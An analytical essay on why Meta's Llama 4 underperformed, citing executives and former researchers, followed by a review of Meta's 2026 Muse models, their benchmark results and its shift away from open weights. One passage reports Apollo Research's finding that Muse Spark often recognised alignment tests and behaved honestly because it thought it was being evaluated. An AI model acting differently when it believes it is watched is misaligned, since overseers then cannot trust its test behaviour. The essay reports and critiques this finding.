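Llama 4 fell short even though Meta had plenty of money and three successful generations of Llama behind it. Bosworth told Kantrowitz that a healthy laboratory builds a base model while some of its people develop an incremental improvement and others look for entirely new strategies. Meta instead put everything it had into Llama 3, he said, and "unwittingly killed the pipeline". By the time of Llama 4, it had no researchers exploring new strategies, as other laboratories still did, which left it "behind on reasoning, behind on mixture of experts" and behind on other important techniques.

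Bosworth did not explain how Llama 3 used up these later ideas. The Llama 3 models were dense and did not reason at length, so they did not include them. Presumably Meta moved the people who should have been exploring these ideas, and their computing power, onto Llama 3. The release dates fit that guess. Meta released four rounds of Llama 3 models between April and December 2024, and released Llama 4 only four months later.

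The timing of reasoning models supports Bosworth's verdict well. OpenAI started the trend with o1 in September 2024, according to Willison's review of the year, *2025*. DeepSeek followed with R1 in January 2025. Raschka explains in *The State Of LLMs 2025* that DeepSeek's paper was important because it showed that developers can produce reasoning-like behaviour through reinforcement learning. DeepSeek took about four months to respond to o1, while Meta released Llama 4 seven months after o1, still without a reasoning model.

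Mixture of experts fits Bosworth's explanation less well, because Llama 4 did use it. Interconnects lists it among Llama 4's technical advances but describes these as new to Llama and "not new to the industry". DeepSeek V3, released in December 2024, used the same basic design. Meta's late adoption could still have done harm. Its first mixture-of-experts family included Behemoth, so its engineers were learning the design on the largest model they had ever trained. Researchers who were free to explore in 2024 could have found the problems on small models first. If Bosworth is right that Meta had too few such researchers, his explanation also accounts for much of what Patel and colleagues describe.

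LeCun remembers the same period differently. According to The Decoder, he told the Financial Times that the researchers had many new ideas and "really cool stuff" that the product teams should have adopted. He said the teams preferred what was essentially safe and proven, and that a company that does this falls behind. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter about the software industry, notes that Meta's research laboratory, FAIR, built the first Llama, while the generative AI product organisation built every later one. This makes his account believable, because researchers could have ideas without any say in whether Llama used them.

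But "safe" is an odd description of Llama 4. The Kaitchup's *2026 Predictions* calls the model its biggest disappointment of the year but still credits it with "genuinely ambitious engineering choices". Patel and colleagues complain that Meta adopted new designs too readily, which is nearly the opposite of LeCun's complaint. LeCun's criticism fits Llama 3 much better. The Decoder reports that the rift between research and product teams began well before Llama 4 failed, so he may have had the earlier models partly in mind. If so, the two complaints are compatible, because Meta would have played safe with Llama 3, fallen behind, and then tried to catch up by making too many changes at once in Llama 4.

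Semafor's *AI ‘godfather’ LeCun slights Meta’s superintelligence chief Wang* (2026) points out that LeCun's doubts about language models date from the beginning of the ChatGPT era. They are older than his quarrel with Meta's new leadership, which is to his credit. But some of the work he admired was on a different kind of system, which learns from video how the physical world behaves, and it might not have helped a language model at all. If so, Meta could have had plenty of good research and still been short of ideas for Llama.

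Yuandong Tian, formerly a research scientist director at FAIR, told the Chinese video channel Silicon Valley 101 in November 2025 that limited computing resources had caused conflict inside Meta as language models became the industry's main concern. The Star's *Meta Platforms’ AI lay-offs triggered by resource competition, says ex-researcher* (2025) presents this as an explanation of the October lay-offs, so his account bears on Llama 4 only indirectly.

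Researchers could have been short of machines even at a company as rich as Meta. Patel and colleagues quote Meta telling investors in early 2025 that most of its capital spending supported "the core", meaning its existing business. The main Llama 4 training runs were not short of computing. Behemoth alone probably took about 1.4 times as much as the largest Llama 3.1. If there was a shortage, it more likely affected the exploratory work and small tests, where Bosworth, like Patel and colleagues, finds the weakness.

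### Hundreds of people or a few dozen

Zuckerberg blames the way he organised the work. In September 2026 he told Heath that he had wrongly assumed that scaling language models would resemble Meta's other machine-learning work, and that by the time of the launch Meta was "off the trajectory that we needed to be on". The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’* reports these remarks and his remedy, a team small enough for its members to keep the whole project in their heads. In the interview that 龙 covered later that month, Zuckerberg said he had built the Llama 4 team as Meta would for Instagram's recommendations or its advertising system, with hundreds of people or even a thousand working in parallel.

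The comparison with recommendations makes sense. One team can improve the prediction of who will watch a video to the end, test it on a small share of users and keep it if it helps, while another team does the same for comments. A failed trial does little harm, and the teams can do much of their work separately. In pre-training, the data, attention design and routing are all part of one long training run and affect one another, so everyone's choices have to be compatible. The number of pairs of people who might need to agree also grows much faster than the team. A team of n people has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 1,225 for 50 people and 151,525 for the 551 who at one point worked under Al-Dahle.

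Team size alone does not explain why Llama 4 fell short, because the same organisation had built Llama 2 and Llama 3, and Llama 3 did not fail. To complete Zuckerberg's explanation, perhaps the team had grown too much since then, or Llama 3 was similar enough to Llama 2 for people to work separately. The second possibility seems quite plausible given how much Meta changed in Llama 4, but Zuckerberg did not make that argument in the reported remarks.

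Parts of the organisation that replaced it are also large. *The Future of Meta Superintelligence*, a SemiAnalysis follow-up (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026), reports that Meta assigned about 3,000 engineers in May 2026 to create practice tasks and simulated workplaces for training its models. So Zuckerberg's lesson can apply only to the core group that designs and trains the model. The smaller core also did not quickly fix Llama 4's clearest weakness. When Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026, it acknowledged gaps in coding and long-running agent work, according to Fortune (2026).

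Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported for Fortune in September 2025 that Zuckerberg was already calling the core of the new lab "a group science project", with a very flat structure and no deadlines from above. The lack of deadlines suggests that he had come to see them as harmful. Meta seems to have rushed Llama 4, releasing it on a Saturday before the companies hosting it had working software.

Zuckerberg also told his September 2026 interviewer that the period after Llama 4 was the most frightening, because he had believed the work was on track. If he was surprised, either Meta's internal tests were poor or bad results did not reach him. Poor tests would support Patel and colleagues, who think Meta's testing was far behind. If bad results did not reach him, that would suggest a management problem, which a very large organisation would make worse. LeCun's report of Zuckerberg's anger is compatible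 with both explanations.

Too many people and too few machines are also related explanations, because 500 researchers sharing a fixed amount of computing each have a tenth of what 50 would have. Patel and colleagues thought the rebuilt lab would attract researchers partly by offering far more computing per person. Zuckerberg and Tian may therefore be describing the same shortage, Zuckerberg from the top of the company and Tian from a laboratory that was competing for machines.

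### Interests, and the evidence that would help

Bosworth and Zuckerberg are defending a very costly reorganisation. Both blame arrangements that Meta has since replaced, so if they are right, Meta spent the money on the right things. Zuckerberg gave his explanation in an interview with Heath, which Sources' *Mark Zuckerberg on Muse, Meta's biggest AI bet yet* presents mainly as a conversation about the agent app. Still, neither blamed the staff who had left, which would have been easier. Bosworth included himself in the blame, and Zuckerberg called the team's structure his own mistake.

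LeCun and Tian have left Meta. Both worked at FAIR, which lost Llama to the product organisation after the first version, and they have reason to think Meta undervalued its researchers. Patel and colleagues have less of a personal stake, but they say only that they "believe" their technical diagnosis, and an outsider can't inspect the training runs.

Meta has records that would settle much of this. Staffing and computing allocations for 2024 would show whether Meta moved exploratory researchers onto Llama 3, as Bosworth's account implies. Dated prototypes and proposals from FAIR would help decide between Bosworth and LeCun. If the product teams turned down a working reasoning model or a well-tested mixture-of-experts design from researchers, Meta ignored its pipeline. Bosworth is right that the pipeline was empty if no such work existed. A planning document that named Llama 4's intended users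 would be strong evidence against the idea that nobody had chosen any.

Outsiders could test the technical claims by training modest models with and without chunked attention, and with and without a mid-training switch in routing, then comparing them on long texts and reasoning. If either choice made the models much worse, that would strengthen Patel and colleagues' diagnosis, although the result might not hold for a model of Behemoth's size. The best test of Zuckerberg's explanation would be to compare Meta with its rivals. If the laboratories ahead of Meta in April 2025 also had hundreds of people working on one model, then team size alone was not the problem.

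The quality of Meta's later models is weak evidence for or against any of these explanations. Within about a year, Meta brought in new researchers, gave them a smaller core team, greatly expanded its computing capacity and found new sources of training data. Even an excellent model from the new lab would not show which of those changes Llama 4 had needed.

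## Whether Meta's new models bear out the contrast

Bosworth was right that Meta had something better coming. Meta's 2026 models are much better than Llama 4, and in early September one came within four points of the top score on the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis' composite of many tests. By November, though, the strongest Meta model that Artificial Analysis had tested was well behind the leaders again. Meta's clearest advantages were low prices and a few kinds of agent work, in which a model uses other software to carry out a task over many steps.

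### The new lab and its doubters

Zuckerberg called Wang for advice in April 2025, shortly after the launch of Llama 4, and they talked for about 44 minutes. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) reports that Wang sent a long memo two days later about what he would do in Zuckerberg's position. As Zuckerberg remembers it, the memo began with "talent density", the idea that Meta needed few people but very good ones. It also called for a willingness to start from scratch.

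In June Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49 percent non-voting stake in Scale AI and made Wang its first chief AI officer. Wang and Zuckerberg then recruited researchers from rival laboratories for Meta Superintelligence Labs, with pay packages that reportedly reached hundreds of millions of dollars, as Kahn recounts. The small core team that builds the models is called TBD Lab.

By January 2026 outsiders had reasons for doubt. LeCun told the Financial Times that Wang was inexperienced, and Wang had made his name running a data-labelling company rather than a research laboratory. The press had reported friction between Wang and Zuckerberg. The evidence of progress was praise from Meta's own staff for a model nobody else could test.

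Meta's leaders had doubts too. In Cheeky Pint's *Muse Wonder* (2026), a podcast interview by John Collison of the payments company Stripe, Zuckerberg recalled deciding at the end of 2025 to spend something like $100 billion or $200 billion. He said Meta was excited about its progress then, but "we haven't seen the models yet". Wang told Collison that Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, had repeatedly taken him aside at a gathering in Hawaii to warn that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms". Bosworth praised the new models only weeks later. His enthusiasm may have been partly relief, but Li's warning also shows how badly Meta needed the models to be good.

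### From the internal model to Muse Spark

Meta released Muse Spark on 8 April 2026, within the half-year that Heath had reported in January. It was very probably a finished version of the model Bosworth had praised, because it was the new lab's first release and the three months in between left time for the post-training that Avocado still needed. But Dastin had written of several models. Meta called Muse Spark "small and fast by design" and had larger models in development, so employees may have been trying more than one.

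Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) attributes the improvement to nine months of rebuilding the pre-training process. Meta claims the new method can match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the computing. To measure this, its engineers trained small models of increasing size and compared how much computing each method needed to reach the same performance. If, for example, ten times the computing cuts a model's errors by a fifth, a method ten times as efficient would make a fifth fewer errors with the same computing. Maverick took roughly 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations to pre-train, so the new method should need fewer than 2.2 × 10²³ to match it.

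Nobody outside Meta has repeated that comparison, and it is unclear from the launch post whether Maverick's total includes any of the computing used for Behemoth, its teacher model. But Patel and colleagues had complained that Meta tested its designs poorly at small scale before building Llama 4. If Meta's description is accurate, the new lab did the kind of testing they thought was missing.

Muse Spark was also Meta's first reasoning model. Meta reported that reinforcement learning steadily raised both how often the model solved a problem in one attempt and how often it succeeded at least once in 16 attempts. The second standard is much easier to meet. If each attempt has an independent 10 percent chance of success, at least one of 16 will succeed 81 percent of the time. If only the first rate had risen, the training might just have made the model more consistent on problems it could already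 solve occasionally. The rise in both suggests that it also learned to solve problems it previously couldn't.

In training, Meta rewarded correct answers but reduced the reward for long reasoning. In an invented example, a correct answer earns 1 point, minus 0.05 for every thousand tokens of reasoning. A 2,000-token solution would earn 0.9 and an 8,000-token solution 0.6, so training would favour the shorter one. On some mathematics tests, Meta saw the model first improve by reasoning longer, then learn to solve problems in far fewer tokens, and finally improve further by lengthening its reasoning again.

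Independent results supported the efficiency claim. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026) reports that the model used 58 million output tokens on the Intelligence Index, compared with 120 million for GPT-5.4 and 157 million for Claude Opus 4.6. The model scored 52, behind only those two and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It came second on MMMU-Pro, a test of college-level questions with images, with 80.5 percent. Meta had given Artificial Analysis early access, but the testers ran their own measurements.

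By Meta's own figures, Muse Spark came first on HealthBench Hard, a set of difficult health questions, with 42.8 percent. Meta had worked with more than 1,000 physicians on the health training data. The score looks like the result of a decision about what the model was for, and Bosworth had found no such decision behind Llama 4.

Muse Spark remained weak at programming and agent work. It trailed three leading rivals on Terminal-Bench Hard, in which a model works through a command line. On GDPval-AA, which compares models on realistic office work, it scored 1427, against 1676 for GPT-5.4. If the ratings follow the usual scale, a judge should prefer GPT-5.4's work about 81 percent of the time.

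Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception and other dangerous behaviour, found that Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any other model Apollo had observed. Muse Spark frequently identified scenarios as "alignment traps" and reasoned that it should behave honestly because someone was evaluating it. Meta found early signs that this awareness affected the model's behaviour in a small subset of its alignment tests, but decided that this was not a reason to delay the release. Good behaviour in such tests is therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. The benchmark scores are less affected, because a model can't solve a physics question just by recognising that it is being tested.

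In March 2026, shortly before the release, Meta created an applied AI engineering organisation under Maher Saba, who reports to Bosworth. Its job, according to an internal memo, was to build "the data engine" that improves the models. Kahn reported that many observers thought Zuckerberg was hedging his bet on Wang. The new organisation gave Bosworth a more direct stake in Meta's models, so when he discussed them in July, he was talking partly about his own organisation's work.

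### Muse Spark 1.1 to Muse Ember

Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 on 9 July. *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark* (Weiss, 2026) reports Meta's claim that the model surpassed earlier products from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The claim was modest, since those products were no longer the best. *Muse Spark 1.1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gives the model a score of 51 at "xhigh", one of the two settings for the longest reasoning. That was level with GPT-5.4 and well behind Claude Fable 5 at 60 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 59.

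The new version was cheap, however, at about 26 cents per index task against 89 cents for GPT-5.4, as estimated by Artificial Analysis. DeepLearning.AI's *Meta Sparks A Price War* points out that Meta, like Google, can subsidise its models with advertising revenue, while laboratories that depend on subscriptions and developer fees can't. The low price therefore benefits customers but doesn't show that Meta has lower costs.

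Muse Spark 1.2 followed in early August with a score of 57. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it 1631 on the office-work test, up from 1371 for version 1.1 a month before. That put it in fifth place, and Claude Opus 5 led with 1852.

Muse Spark 1.3 brought Meta closest to the top. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026), published on 2 September, gives it 62 at the max setting. Two of Anthropic's model lines were ahead, with Claude Fable 5.1 at 66 and Claude Opus 5 at 63. Only Meta's partners could use the max setting at the time. Everyone else had the xhigh setting, which scored 61, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6.

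As with the Chatbot Arena version of Maverick, the highest score belonged to something most customers couldn't use. The problem is milder here because the two settings were only one point apart and Artificial Analysis reported both with clear labels.

Most of the progress came from agent work. In five months Meta's rating on the second version of the office-work test rose from 1144, for the first Muse Spark, to 1754, for Muse Spark 1.3 at max. At those ratings, a judge should prefer the newer model's work about 97 percent of the time. Meta had said in April that it was investing in this area, where its models were weak, and the scores suggest the investment worked.

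Meta released a larger model in October. Its *Muse Wonder* (2026) introduces two models, Muse Wonder and the stronger Muse Wonder Full, and claims leading results on personal and professional agent tasks. Developers could build products on Muse Wonder from 12 October, but Wonder Full was available only to subscribers of Muse Code, Meta's coding tool. Artificial Analysis later scored Muse Wonder at 44 on its index, using the model's max setting. Claude Opus 5.5 had scored 58 on the same version of the index, GPT-6 Astra 57 and Gemini 4 Argon 50.

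In the launch post, Meta addressed the suspicion that developers train models to do well on popular benchmarks and little else, a practice often called "benchmaxxing". Its researchers plotted each model's score on tasks they had targeted in post-training against its score on tasks they had not, at several lengths of reasoning. For a given score on the targeted tasks, Wonder Full did better on the untargeted ones than the pattern for Muse Spark 1.3 predicted. Meta attributes the difference to Wonder Full's larger base model.

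That is a sensible way to look for overtraining, and more informative than a denial. Meta chose the tasks in both groups, though, and compared only its own models. The comparison shows that Wonder Full generalises better than Muse Spark 1.3, but not that either generalises as well as Claude or GPT-6.

As of early December 2026, Meta's newest model appears to be Muse Ember, a small model for routine agent work such as reading documents and handling parts of a coding job. Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026), from 9 November, reports that it matched Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's small model, at 14 cents per task compared with Haiku's 41 cents. Muse Ember came within eight points of Muse Wonder, which cost $6.95 per task, about 50 times as much.

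### How 62 became 44

Meta's best score on the Artificial Analysis index fell from 62 in September to a reported 52 for Muse Wonder in October and 44 in November because Artificial Analysis replaced its tests with harder ones, not because any model got worse. A score therefore means little without the version of the index that produced it.

Artificial Analysis (2026) moved the index towards agent work in June with version 4.1. The first Muse Spark fell from 52 to 43, partly because it was weakest at agent work. A minor update on 6 August improved the grading, which raised scores slightly. Muse Spark 1.3 scored 62 on that version two days before it was replaced. On 4 September Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped a science test that the best models had nearly mastered and added long office projects with thousands of source files. It also gave more weight to private questions, which developers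 can't train on. Muse Wonder scored 52 after this change and before version 5.

Version 5 of the index was released on 27 October. Artificial Analysis (2026) weights office work, coding, science and general knowledge at a quarter each, and 60 percent of the index is now based on private questions or answers. One new coding test measures whether the people who maintain a software project would accept the model's change, which is a harder standard than passing automatic checks.

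The table groups the scores by version, so only scores in the same row are comparable. The last column gives the highest rival score at the time Artificial Analysis published the Muse results or, for version 5, launched that version.

| Version and period | Llama 4 Maverick | Muse models | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, April | 18 | Muse Spark 52 | not stated |
| 4.1, July | not stated | Muse Spark 43; Muse Spark 1.1 51 | Claude Fable 5, 60 |
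| 4.1.1, August to early September | 14 | Muse Glimmer 35; Muse Spark 1.1 53; 1.2 57; 1.3 62 | Claude Fable 5.1, 66 |
| 5, from late October | no score | Muse Glimmer 6; Muse Ember 36; Muse Spark 1.3 37; Muse Wonder 44 | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 (at launch) |

Two versions therefore include scores for both Llama 4 and a Muse model. In April Muse Spark led Maverick by 34 points, and in August Muse Spark 1.2 led it by 43. Maverick's score of 18 can only come from applying the newer tests to the old model. Artificial Analysis described it as Maverick's score at release, but had given the model 49 in April 2025.

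These leads are very large, but they overstate Meta's achievement, because Maverick was an old model that didn't reason at length before answering. By August 2026 almost any serious laboratory could have beaten Llama 4. For example, Google's Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model with less than a tenth of Maverick's parameters, scored 30 to Maverick's 14.

It is fairer to compare each model with its rivals at the time of its release. Maverick ranked third in a chart that apparently excluded reasoning models, the strongest at the time, whereas Muse Spark ranked fourth with reasoning models included. Muse Spark 1.3 then narrowed the gap with first place to four points. By this measure, Bosworth's contrast was sound, at least until September.

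Meta does worse on version 5. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* page gives that model a score of 37, which is 21 points behind Claude Opus 5.5. Muse Wonder scores 44, still 14 points behind, at nearly three times Muse Spark 1.3's cost per task. Its score equals the median that Artificial Analysis reports for other models in Muse Spark 1.3's price range. A Google model took first place the day after version 5 appeared, so Meta's distance from the top did not shrink.

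Harder tests and stronger rival models released since September explain most of Muse Spark 1.3's decline, without any special fault at Meta. GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, scored 60 in early September, close to Muse Spark 1.3, and probably lost about as many points on version 5. Artificial Analysis names it with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which scored 33, at the top of the released open-weight models on that version. GLM-5.3's probable drop makes it less convincing that Muse Spark 1.3 did worse on the private questions because Meta had trained it to public tests.

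### Meta's purpose for Muse

Bosworth's first complaint was that Llama 4 had no point of view. If he meant that nobody had decided what it was for, Muse does better. Zuckerberg told Collison that Meta trains its models "end-to-end to be good personal agents", and that this calls for a particular mix of skills. He said Wang had concentrated on images and video from the start because they matter so much to how people use Meta's services. Zuckerberg's favourite example is his own gym, where he has cameras and his agent coaches him in mixed martial arts during the minute between rounds.

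Muse Wonder's features fit this purpose. What Meta calls Active Memory is meant to carry facts about a user between conversations and retrieve them when relevant. Active Focus means continuing with a long task despite setbacks, while checking with the user before important steps. An agent that handles someone's insurance claim over several weeks needs both features much more than a chatbot that answers isolated questions does.

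Since April, though, Meta has widened the purpose of its models. The Muse Wonder launch post covers professional agents, law, finance and complex software as well as personal help, and Meta offers Muse Ember to developers for contract reviews and coding jobs. These uses are less like Instagram or planning a wedding. Meta could reasonably answer that a personal agent also writes software, as Zuckerberg's coach does when it processes video, but by the end of the year the list of intended users was again fairly long.

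The best evidence of a definite purpose is Meta's agent app, also called Muse, which launched in the United States on 8 September. Witman reports that it quickly became the most popular free app on Apple's App Store, with 2.5 million downloads in about two weeks. People who download Muse have at least chosen the agent, whereas Meta AI's users in 2025 mostly came across it inside WhatsApp. Still, people download apps out of curiosity as well as for their quality, and the early downloads can't be credited to Muse Wonder, which wasn't yet in the app when Meta announced it.

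No independent test directly measures how well Muse serves its intended purpose. Most of the Intelligence Index concerns office work, coding, science and general knowledge, and none of it tests whether an agent remembers a family's allergies. Meta publishes a "Personal Superintelligence Index", but this is an internal composite. Zuckerberg's 2025 complaint about public benchmarks therefore largely holds for Muse, and outsiders can judge its general ability better than the quality Meta cares about most.

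### Its best results

On Bosworth's other test, whether a model is amazing at anything, Muse has a better record than Llama 4, but not an overwhelming one. Muse Spark 1.3 came first on a benchmark in its intended field, Tau3-Bench Banking, which tests agents that use software tools to handle banking requests. It scored 52 percent, one point ahead of Qwen3.8 Max and Grok 4.6 and five ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, but it did so at its max setting, which the public couldn't yet use.

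Muse Wonder's strongest independent result is on AutomationBench-AA, which tests routine business workflows. It matched GPT-6 Astra, as did the smaller Muse Ember, with 68.1 percent. Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) gives Ember only 37.8 on a benchmark of the same name, though this is still far above the 13.9 it gives Claude Haiku 5.5. Meta probably counted only workflows that the model completed from beginning to end, which would explain the lower score.

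Meta's new models have succeeded most consistently on price. In September no model with an index score of 59 or more cost less per task than Muse Spark 1.3 at xhigh, and in November no cheaper model scored as high as Ember. Low price was also Maverick's main strength, but Muse Spark 1.3 scored close to the top, while Maverick was some way behind the best models of its day.

Meta's models no longer use so few tokens. Muse Spark 1.3 at max needed 123 million output tokens for version 5 of the index, almost twice the median for comparable models. Muse Wonder is not cheap to run either. Part of Meta's progress apparently comes from longer reasoning and larger models, as it does for its rivals.

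Factual knowledge is a persistent weakness. On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall that also penalises invented answers, the first Muse Spark answered 45 percent of questions correctly, version 1.1 answered 41 percent and version 1.2 answered 38 percent. Over the same releases, the hallucination rate, which measures how often a model answers wrongly when it should have declined, fell from 73 to 28 percent. Meta had made the models more likely to decline when they lacked an answer, but had not improved their recall.

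Ember takes this furthest. Out of 100 questions, it answers 21 correctly, declines 64, and gets about 15 wrong or only partly right. Claude Haiku 5.5 gets about 35 right, but its hallucination rate is twice as high. In version 5 of the index, accuracy on this test counts for 10 percent of the total and avoiding hallucination for 5 percent. If the scores count in proportion to these weights, Ember loses about 1.4 points to Haiku on accuracy and regains about 0.9 by hallucinating less.

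How much this matters depends on the task. An agent that can search the web or read a company's files needs less knowledge of its own, and one that stops when unsure is safer than one that guesses. But a model that leaves nearly two-thirds of quick factual questions unanswered is less useful to a person asking them.

Meta was still using rivals' models in July 2026, the month it released Muse Spark 1.1. This suggests that Meta did not yet consider Muse the best choice for every kind of work. It doesn't prove that Meta's own models were poor, since a company can prefer one model for its engineers and another for its apps.

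### From open weights to mostly closed

Muse Spark was Meta's first major language model without downloadable weights. At first, the only developers with access were selected partners in a private preview, and others could not pay for it. Kahn observed that this made Muse Spark more proprietary than rivals' paid models. DeepLearning.AI's *Life After Llama* likewise treats the release as a turn away from the open-weight strategy, though Meta said it hoped to open future versions.

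Meta partly returned to open models in August. Zuckerberg argued in an essay that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI and that American open models were needed to compete with Chinese ones, according to Fortune (2026). Meta published an open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, the same day and promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. Ars Technica called the company's AI strategy "struggling" in the headline of *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026).

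Glimmer is close to what many hobbyists had wanted from Llama 4. It has 30 billion parameters, all of them active, and takes about 18 GB of memory at 4 bits per parameter, compared with 200 GB for Maverick. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports that the model scored 21 points above Maverick and runs on a good laptop or a single gaming card. Unlike the Llama licences, its Apache 2.0 licence puts almost no restrictions on commercial use or modified versions.

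Glimmer was still not the best model of its size. Alibaba's slightly smaller Qwen3.6 27B scored 38 to Glimmer's 35. Glimmer hallucinated at a rate of 82 percent, compared with 49 percent for the Qwen model, and Glimmer's rating for office work was 953, below the human baseline of 1,000. On version 5 of the index, Glimmer gets 6 points, mainly because the new tests are much harder.

Glimmer is no longer the only exception to Meta's closed approach. On 15 October Meta kept its other promise by releasing Muse Spark Open, which PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies as version 1.2. The model has 816 billion parameters in total, about twice as many as Maverick, and uses 42 billion per token.

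Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) promotes the model for home use on two Apple Mac Studios with 512 GB of memory each. At 8 bits per parameter, the model takes up 816 GB of their combined 1,024 GB. Each machine can read 1.2 terabytes a second, and generating each token requires reading 42 GB of active parameters. The pair can therefore generate at most 29 tokens a second if they take turns, or 57 if they split every step perfectly. Those speeds are usable, but two such computers are well beyond most hobbyists' budgets.

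The superlative in Meta's title is plausible. On the day of the release, Artificial Analysis listed an Nvidia model with a score of 26 as the leading American open-weight model. Muse Spark 1.2 had been only five points behind Muse Spark 1.3 at max in September, and 1.3 later scored 37 on a harder version of the index. But the claim covers only US models, and the strongest open-weight competition comes from China. The licence is also more restrictive than Glimmer's, with what Meta calls limited commercial terms.

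Meta kept its best model closed. Wang gave security and performance as the reasons (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). The security argument has some force, since a developer can't recall weights once people have downloaded them, and users can train away a model's refusals. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training for this reason. Meta also has an obvious commercial reason, since competitors can't host a closed model and undercut Meta's price. Zuckerberg's warning about control by a few companies is harder to reconcile with Meta giving away the older model and keeping the newest.

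### What outside testers lose

Closed weights make it harder to check Meta's claims. The most useful checks on Llama 4 in 2025, such as vLLM's repeat of Meta's tests and the comparison with the Arena version, required the released model.

With a closed model, testers send questions to Meta's computers and receive answers. They can't confirm that the version they tested is the one customers get, or that Meta hasn't changed it since. They also can't look inside it or retrain it to find out why it succeeds or fails. Their access depends on Meta too. Artificial Analysis had no public connection to the first Muse Spark, so it could only estimate that model's score for later versions of the index. No independent index score has appeared for Muse Wonder Full, because developers can't reach it outside Muse Code.

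Meta runs its closed models itself, so a faulty installation at another company can't make them look worse than they are, as one did with Scout. Artificial Analysis also tested most of the Muse models within a day or so of release, much sooner than anyone established how well Llama 4 really performed. But these quick scores depend more on trusting Meta to serve everyone the same model.

Outsiders can check at least one model in the family by testing Muse Spark Open and comparing its results with the scores that Artificial Analysis published for version 1.2 in August. The extra safety training may affect the results, so a small difference would prove little, but a large one would be worth explaining, as was the difference between the two versions of Maverick.
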